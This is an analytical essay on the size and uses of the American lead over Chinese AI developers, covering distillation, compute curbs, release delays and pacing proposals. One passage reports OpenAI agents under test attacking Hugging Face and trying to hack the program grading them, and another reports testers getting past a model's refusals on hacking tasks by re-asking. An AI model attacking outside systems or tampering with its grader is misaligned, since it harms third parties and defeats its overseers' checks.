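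A 90 percent cut from 180 million messages would leave 18 million, more than Anthropic reported in February, while a 99 percent cut would leave fewer than 2 million. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because the customer has to see the code and many of the steps the model takes, and a Chinese developer can check the result by running it.

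Restrictions on distillation data and on rented chips should affect Chinese companies at different times. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Chan told Lin that losing distillation data would affect the companies sooner, because they use it in post-training to improve existing models. Losing rented chips would affect the large initial training runs for new flagship models.

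Some effects have already appeared, though the evidence comes mostly from companies and unnamed sources. Z.ai expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule. One source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't be the whole cause, since it was only a week old, though data centres may have turned Chinese customers away before it took effect. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects slower training and later updates for the company's Hunyuan models. Bloomberg reported that Asia now has spare data-centre capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers are leaving.

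A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign computing power. That alone would raise Moonshot's average lag by about three months, since a company's newest model is on average half a release interval old. Larger companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are better protected because they have stockpiled Nvidia chips, while Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek depend on frequent releases to raise money. China could also let in some of the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, and middlemen may find capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan.

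### Whether the lag will reach nine months

Tom's Hardware suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months, but it named no forecaster and gave no method. It attributes its starting range of three to six months to Mozilla. The formula gives a rough check on the nine-month figure. It starts from IFP's 6.5 months and assumes that each halving of Chinese compute adds 3.25 months.

| Change | Eventual lag |
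|---|---|
| Chinese developers lose a quarter of their compute | 7.8 months |
| They lose a third | 8.4 months |
| Distillation becomes half as useful | 9.8 months |
| They lose a third, and distillation becomes half as useful | 11.7 months |

A lead of nine months is therefore plausible, and isn't even a pessimistic estimate for China if both restrictions work. But all of these numbers are projections that depend on IFP's estimates. Only the lag on existing models and, if Anthropic's count is right, the fall in harvested data have been measured. Nobody has yet measured how much either restriction has reduced the ability of a Chinese model.

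The lag also can't grow by more than one month per month while the tests stay the same. Starting from 6.5 months in early December 2026, it would reach nine months in late February 2027 if Chinese developers made no progress. If they improved at half the American pace, it would take until May, and at three-quarters of the pace, until October. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year", because it will show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the lag may start to shrink again before it reaches nine months.

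### Models that haven't been released

The best-documented case of a developer using a model before the public could is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Staff gained access to a version on 24 February 2026, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the final one. Anthropic launched the model on 7 April through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its commercial model Claude Fable 5, which has almost the same estimated score, followed on 9 June. Scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would reach that level on 7 March 2027, so the length of the lag would depend on which of the American dates it is measured from.

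| American date | Lag on 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff get access, 24 February 2026 | 12.4 months |
| Mythos Preview launches, 7 April 2026 | 11 months |
| Claude Fable 5 launches, 9 June 2026 | 8.9 months |

Evidence about other models is thinner. In July scaling01 presumed that OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had already finished training, and thought legal uncertainty was delaying their release. The blogger also estimated that more thorough safety testing in the United States might hide another month of the lead. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to Epoch AI's seven because American developers often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers usually release theirs quickly. Both figures are personal estimates. Chinese developers also hold models back at times, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks.

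Outsiders can read too much into secrecy. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said he didn't think OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything internally that should greatly increase outsiders' alarm about AI speeding up its own development, though he stressed that he lacked full information (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). His remark concerned that specific risk, so it is compatible with a private lead of a month or two.

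Release delays could make China appear to catch up without any change in research. Suppose American developers are 8.5 months ahead in research but hold their models back two months longer than Chinese developers do, so the measured lag is 6.5 months. If the Americans then delayed every new model by six more months while Chinese developers kept up their pace, the public frontier would stop rising for half a year and the score gap would shrink. The measured lag would eventually fall to half a month, but the research lead would still be 8.5 months.

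However, Chinese developers might not keep up their pace, because they can't distil models they don't have access to. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar channels. If the homegrown part were negligible, a six-month delay in American releases would also delay Chinese models by six months, returning the measured lag to 6.5 months and increasing the research lead to 14.5 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers' own compute would limit the research lead to about 13 months even if they could distil nothing.

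## What a lead of a few months would allow

While advising the White House on AI, David Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. People who agree with him see at least four uses for those months. Defenders could prepare for attacks, developers could slow down to make their models safer, the leading country could extend its lead as AI speeds up AI research, or it could gain economically and militarily before the other caught up. Each use needs a different kind of lead, so six months can be plenty for one and useless for another. Two months is near the bottom of this year's estimates of the American lead, six months is close to the measured average, and 18 months is in the middle of the range that Anthropic wants.

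### Time for defenders to prepare

The argument for a preparation window is that closed models become good at finding and exploiting software flaws before any downloadable model does, so their developers can let defenders use them first. Defenders can then repair the flaws before attackers have an equally good model that nobody can monitor or withdraw. AISI gives this as one reason for measuring the cyber lag, which it put at four to seven months in July 2026.

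Some evidence suggests that defenders can use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. But Firefox has an expert security team and updates itself on most users' machines, so it is close to the best case for defenders.

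The window ends when a model's weights are released, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. The safeguards are often weak even when left in place. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

The window between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was a little under five months for Anthropic's partners, who got Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and the two models completed similar numbers of attacks in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench. Everyone else had to wait for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, which left them less than 12 weeks, and its safety filters may get in the way of legitimate security work. GLM-5.3 probably owes part of its score to memorised code, so the real window may have been longer.

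A lead of a few months may be too short for defenders, because finding a flaw is quicker than repairing it everywhere. Suppose defenders need two months to find and fix the flaws, and after that half of the remaining machines install the update every two months. With a two-month lead, every machine is still exposed when attackers get a comparable model. With six months, a quarter are exposed, and with 18 months, fewer than one in 200. Hospitals and factories that run old equipment may take much longer, so even 18 months could be too short for them.

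Some attackers also won't wait until they can download a model. Criminals can open accounts with closed models under false names, though the developer may catch them. A Chinese security agency could use a Chinese developer's model before its public release. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had reached the level of Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure. To reduce that danger, it is much better for the United States to be slightly ahead than slightly behind.

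AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so the tests may exaggerate what a downloaded model can do to a well-protected company. If so, those companies would have more time than the measured lag suggests.

The relevant lead is the time between defenders' first access to a model and the release of equally capable weights. Capability here is measured on cyber tests, because a general index is a poor substitute. The developer's nationality doesn't matter, since an American company that published equally capable weights would also end the lead.

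### Room to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American developers should use part of their lead to slow down. His reasoning has four parts:

1. Slower progress would give developers time to make their models safer.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down as well.
3. It would be dangerous for China to take the lead.
4. American developers can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

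In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the safety risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers had nothing relevant to study. He changed his mind partly because OpenAI's agents, while being tested, attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and tried to hack the program grading them.

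Others question the size of the benefit. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, and worry that governments would manage it badly.

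The arithmetic supports Amodei if Chinese developers keep going at full speed. Suppose the Americans have a six-month lead and halve their pace. China catches up after 12 months, by which time the Americans have made six months' progress and are six months behind where they would have been. A gentler slowdown would make the lead last longer, but the total delay would still be six months.

The answer changes if Chinese developers slow down when American ones do. If the Americans work at a fraction f of their normal pace and the Chinese at a fraction c of theirs,

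delay gained before China draws level = lead × (1 − f) ÷ (c − f)

| Lead | Delay gained if China keeps full speed | Delay gained if China slows to three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |

The table assumes that American developers halve their pace and that both sides would otherwise progress equally fast. A six-month lead then provides Amodei's extra year only if China slows too, while an 18-month lead provides it either way. A two-month lead is too short in both cases. Even an 18-month lead falls short of Lifland's "many years" unless China slows too.

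China would probably slow somewhat, because its companies would have weaker American models to distil and, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes, fewer algorithms worth stealing. ChinaTalk adds that American companies could give up a large share of their chips and lose less ground than expected, because each improvement in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. Nobody has tested any of this, and the fraction c is a guess.

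*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead in months is the wrong limit. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, compared with the seven to one calculated from IFP's figures. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one. If the two had equally good models, the American company could match the Chinese company's research with 29 percent of its chips (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety and customers.

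China could try to cancel that advantage by pooling its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one laboratory. But it compared China's supply with a cluster of about 100,000 chips, and Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about a third of all the computing power available to China this year. Pooling would also mean taking chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which use them to serve customers. One estimate is that OpenAI has as much computing power as the whole Chinese industry. If that is right, even pooling all of China's chips would only match one American company.

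### How far ahead is far enough

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. They wanted tighter export controls and better protection against distillation, so that the United States would be further ahead and could then slow down. Amodei says that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian concludes that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better, which means the time to slow down may never come.

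The delay formula suggests an answer to Qian's question. If China keeps going at full speed, the United States needs a lead at least as long as the delay it wants, so Amodei's extra year or two requires a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic says the United States could lock in that lead by acting against chip smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. Those measures would also help Anthropic's business, but its target is specific enough to check.

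Qian's deeper objection is that fear of China's engineers, electricity and data drives the decision about a slowdown more than any number does. Qian argues that none of these supposed advantages could produce better models during a slowdown, noting that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that Chinese and American developers train on largely the same internet. The argument is persuasive for the next year or so but weaker over five years, when Chinese chip production might catch up enough to use the electricity.

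Washington could extend the lead by speeding up American research, including by letting models do more of it, but that would defeat the lead's purpose by bringing forward the abilities that pacing is meant to delay. Restricting Chinese access to chips doesn't have this problem.

Planning a pacing policy requires an estimate of how long China would take to reach the current American level, including unreleased models, with less American help. The published lag is only a starting point. If Chinese companies progressed at half their usual pace on their own, a six-month lag would give the United States a year. If American companies stopped research altogether but Chinese companies still had a backlog of American material to learn from, it could have less than a year.

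### What Anthropic's six-week delay cost

Anthropic has provided a small test of these ideas. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long initial training run) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

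Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead, but according to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress shows that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, and the company can improve existing models in the meantime.

The effect may be so small because pretraining uses a shrinking share of companies' computing power. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining would fall to 7 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, from 67 percent in early 2024. Seven percent of six weeks is about three days. The match with the forecast may be partly luck, since the forecast comes from a much more detailed model, but it makes the result easier to believe.

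Two other proposals would take more time. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting group's latest model to estimate how much each wait would postpone superintelligence.

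| Measure | Forecast delay | Share of a 2-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 3–5% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days | 61% | 20% | 7% |
| 60-day wait for every model | 126 days | 207% | 69% | 23% |

The waits add up because they apply to every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. The shares assume that China doesn't slow down at all. Lifland's own estimates for fully automated AI research are shorter, about two weeks for the 14-day wait and two months for the longer one. All of these forecasts have wide ranges. Only the wait in the last row would use up most of a six-month lead, and even that falls well short of an extra year.

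If one American company paused, the American lead would not shrink by the length of the pause, because the lead depends on the best model from any American company. If Anthropic paused while OpenAI kept working, China would gain almost nothing. The pause would hurt Anthropic, which is why Amodei wants the government to make every company wait.

Critics doubt that outsiders can learn much from the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. That claim is probably true, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The blog also quotes Amodei's remark that Anthropic had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from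 February to June. Delaying a release loses customers and publicity, but it didn't directly hold back Anthropic's research, because its staff could use the model throughout.

### The prospect of agreement with Beijing

If China agreed to slow down as well, the American lead would no longer limit how long the delay could last. Amodei's plan ends with global coordination, but he puts it after evaluators inside companies and agreements among democracies, and is doubtful about how much is possible. Lifland instead wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

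Beijing has so far rejected the idea of a joint slowdown. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering and the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. That article, an opinion piece, argues that China has good reasons to refuse. Amodei pairs pacing with tighter export controls, so a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead. China would also be accepting a limit just as its advantage in electricity began to matter.

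Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes slowing AI development because he believes the United States must not lose its lead.

Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and it is hard to imagine Beijing simply accepting it. A freeze hurts the follower more when the gap is wide. By that logic, China would be more willing to sign one if it were two months behind than if it were 18 months behind, but the United States would be less willing. A large lead could still help if Chinese leaders came to fear what unrestrained American companies might build.

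The more modest proposals don't depend on the size of the lead. IFP recommends that Washington use the existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to check compliance. Neither side could trust a limit on training without them. The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. Semafor's *View* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The incident channel agreed in September is far more limited than that plan, though it would be useful in an emergency.

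### Whether a small lead can grow

If AI does much of the work of building better AI, a developer with a better model can do research faster and use it to build a still better model. Anthropic argues that more computing power lets a company run more experiments and find better algorithms, so its advantage "compounds" into a durable lead.

As with time horizons, a lead of a given number of months represents more progress when progress is faster, but faster progress doesn't by itself add months to the lead.

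A simple model shows how strong the feedback has to be. Measure progress in months of work at today's pace, and suppose that the speed of research doubles each time a developer makes a further D months' worth of progress:

speed of research = 2^(progress ÷ D)

The table gives the gap between leader and follower today and a year from now, for weak feedback (D is five years) and strong feedback (D is one year). The gaps are in months of progress at today's pace.

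| Lead | Weak feedback: today → in a year | Strong feedback: today → in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.0 → 2.3 | 1.9 → 5.5 |
| 6 months | 5.8 → 6.7 | 5.2 → 13.1 |
| 18 months | 16.4 → 18.7 | 12.3 → 25.6 |

The gap in progress that a six-month lead represents doubles within a year only if research speed doubles at least once for every 15 months' worth of progress. If progress speeds up research only weakly, the gap hardly changes. A larger lead doesn't grow proportionally faster than a small one, so the argument doesn't support any particular number of months.

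No one has a good measurement of the real rate. Amodei says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about this summer, mainly because models help to build their successors. Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but are less sure how much this will speed up model improvement. Writing code faster doesn't help much if researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for task length is shorter than its earlier ones, which is consistent with models speeding up AI research, but METR also changed its tests.

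Computing power limits the process. Parrack estimates that an American company with 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. That implies research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a company would need four times as many chips to double its pace. In the strong-feedback case, the formula gives infinite speed after about 17 months, which is impossible. Researchers, human or artificial, would be short of chips long before then.

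The same limit gives the United States an advantage that does lengthen its lead in months. If American research ran 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead would grow by nearly half a month every month, from six months to almost 12 in a year. That growth would come from the chips and depend little on the existing lead, since the United States would gain the same extra months even if the two countries started level.

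Copying limits how far a lead can grow. If Chinese developers can learn each new American method four months after its discovery, and have the chips to use it, they will never be much more than four months behind in methods. Distillation similarly limits the gap between public models.

Theft could end the lead overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while a foreign state can steal a model's weights or its developer's secrets, and says the leading companies aren't on track to prevent this. Theft wouldn't give China more chips, however. If China stole everything and American research then ran 1.9 times as fast as China's, the United States would regain a six-month lead in a little over a year, provided that nobody stole anything again. Anthropic gave weight security as a main reason for its six-week delay, which is much shorter than the time needed to rebuild the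 lead.

The AI Futures Project's proposal for pacing assumes, as an example, that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work would take 18 months at full speed. With a two-month American lead, Chinese developers would be 16 months into that period when the Americans finished it. With a six-month lead they would be two-thirds of the way through, and with an 18-month lead they would only be starting. Most of the progress in an accelerating process comes near the end, so developers two-thirds of the way through the period could still be far behind in ability. The leader might need most of its remaining months to keep its own systems under control.

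Compounding needs a lead in research, which can be longer than the public lag because it counts unreleased models.

### Being first against using it widely

Amodei and Trump both assume that a country with better models gains power over one with worse models. This assumption holds only if the better model can do something important that the other can't, the leader uses that ability before the follower catches up, and the benefit outlasts the lead. Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the link between better models and power more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

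Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the best-developed alternative view. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues from past industrial revolutions that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy over decades. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because it applied machine-based manufacturing more widely and trained enough engineers to do so. If AI follows the same pattern, a head start of a few months in inventing it matters little.

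Several writers conclude that China is therefore better placed. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April, argues that no single threshold in AI confers a permanent advantage, and that China is probably adopting AI faster. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts models that are one or two years behind and puts them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. Brookings notes that China's AI Plus programme aims at wide use in industry and public services. Anthropic ranks model quality as the most important front in the competition, but accepts that faster adoption of slightly weaker models could outweigh the difference in quality.

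Ding's work supports only part of this conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing innovations than at spreading them, and that observers overrate its technological power as a result. Factory robots and free chatbots are signs of adoption, but they don't show how many ordinary firms use AI well.

Using AI widely also takes chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with less computing power can still develop competitive models but can't deploy them as broadly or try as many approaches. Parrack's figure gives the United States nine times China's computing power. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else ((9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5). The gap in economic output would probably be smaller, because AI would do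 the most valuable work first and each extra copy would add less.

Market data point the other way for now. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter fell from around 70 percent to about 30 percent in a year. Price is an obvious reason, because DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 costs $5. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so big companies may behave differently. American firms also still dominate the expensive end of the market.

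A head start can matter less than the speed of adoption. Suppose 10 percent of American firms adopt a new kind of AI each year, and Chinese firms start later but adopt at 12.5 percent a year. If the American lead is two months, China catches up ten months after American firms start. With a six-month lead it takes two and a half years, and with an 18-month lead it takes seven and a half. If Chinese firms adopted more slowly than American ones, as Ding's view of China suggests, the American advantage would grow from the start, however short the lead.

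Military advantage depends on how quickly armed forces can use a new model. Anthropic says a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting, swarm coordination or the discovery of software flaws in "weeks, not years". It also says the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. That timeline is believable for software that runs on existing equipment, but new weapons take far longer. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who studied how electricity changed warfare, concluded that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are broad but delayed, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

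A two-month lead could be enough for a cyber operation that an agency can prepare in weeks, especially if the operation leaves hidden access that lasts after the other side catches up. Six months might be enough to put new software on drones already in service, if commanders trust it without long trials. Even 18 months is short compared with the time needed to design a new aircraft or retrain an army, so the follower could have an equally good model before the leader had finished. In all these cases, the relevant lead is the time between one side fielding a system and the other fielding its equivalent. Neither country publishes those dates, and model release dates are a poor guide to them.
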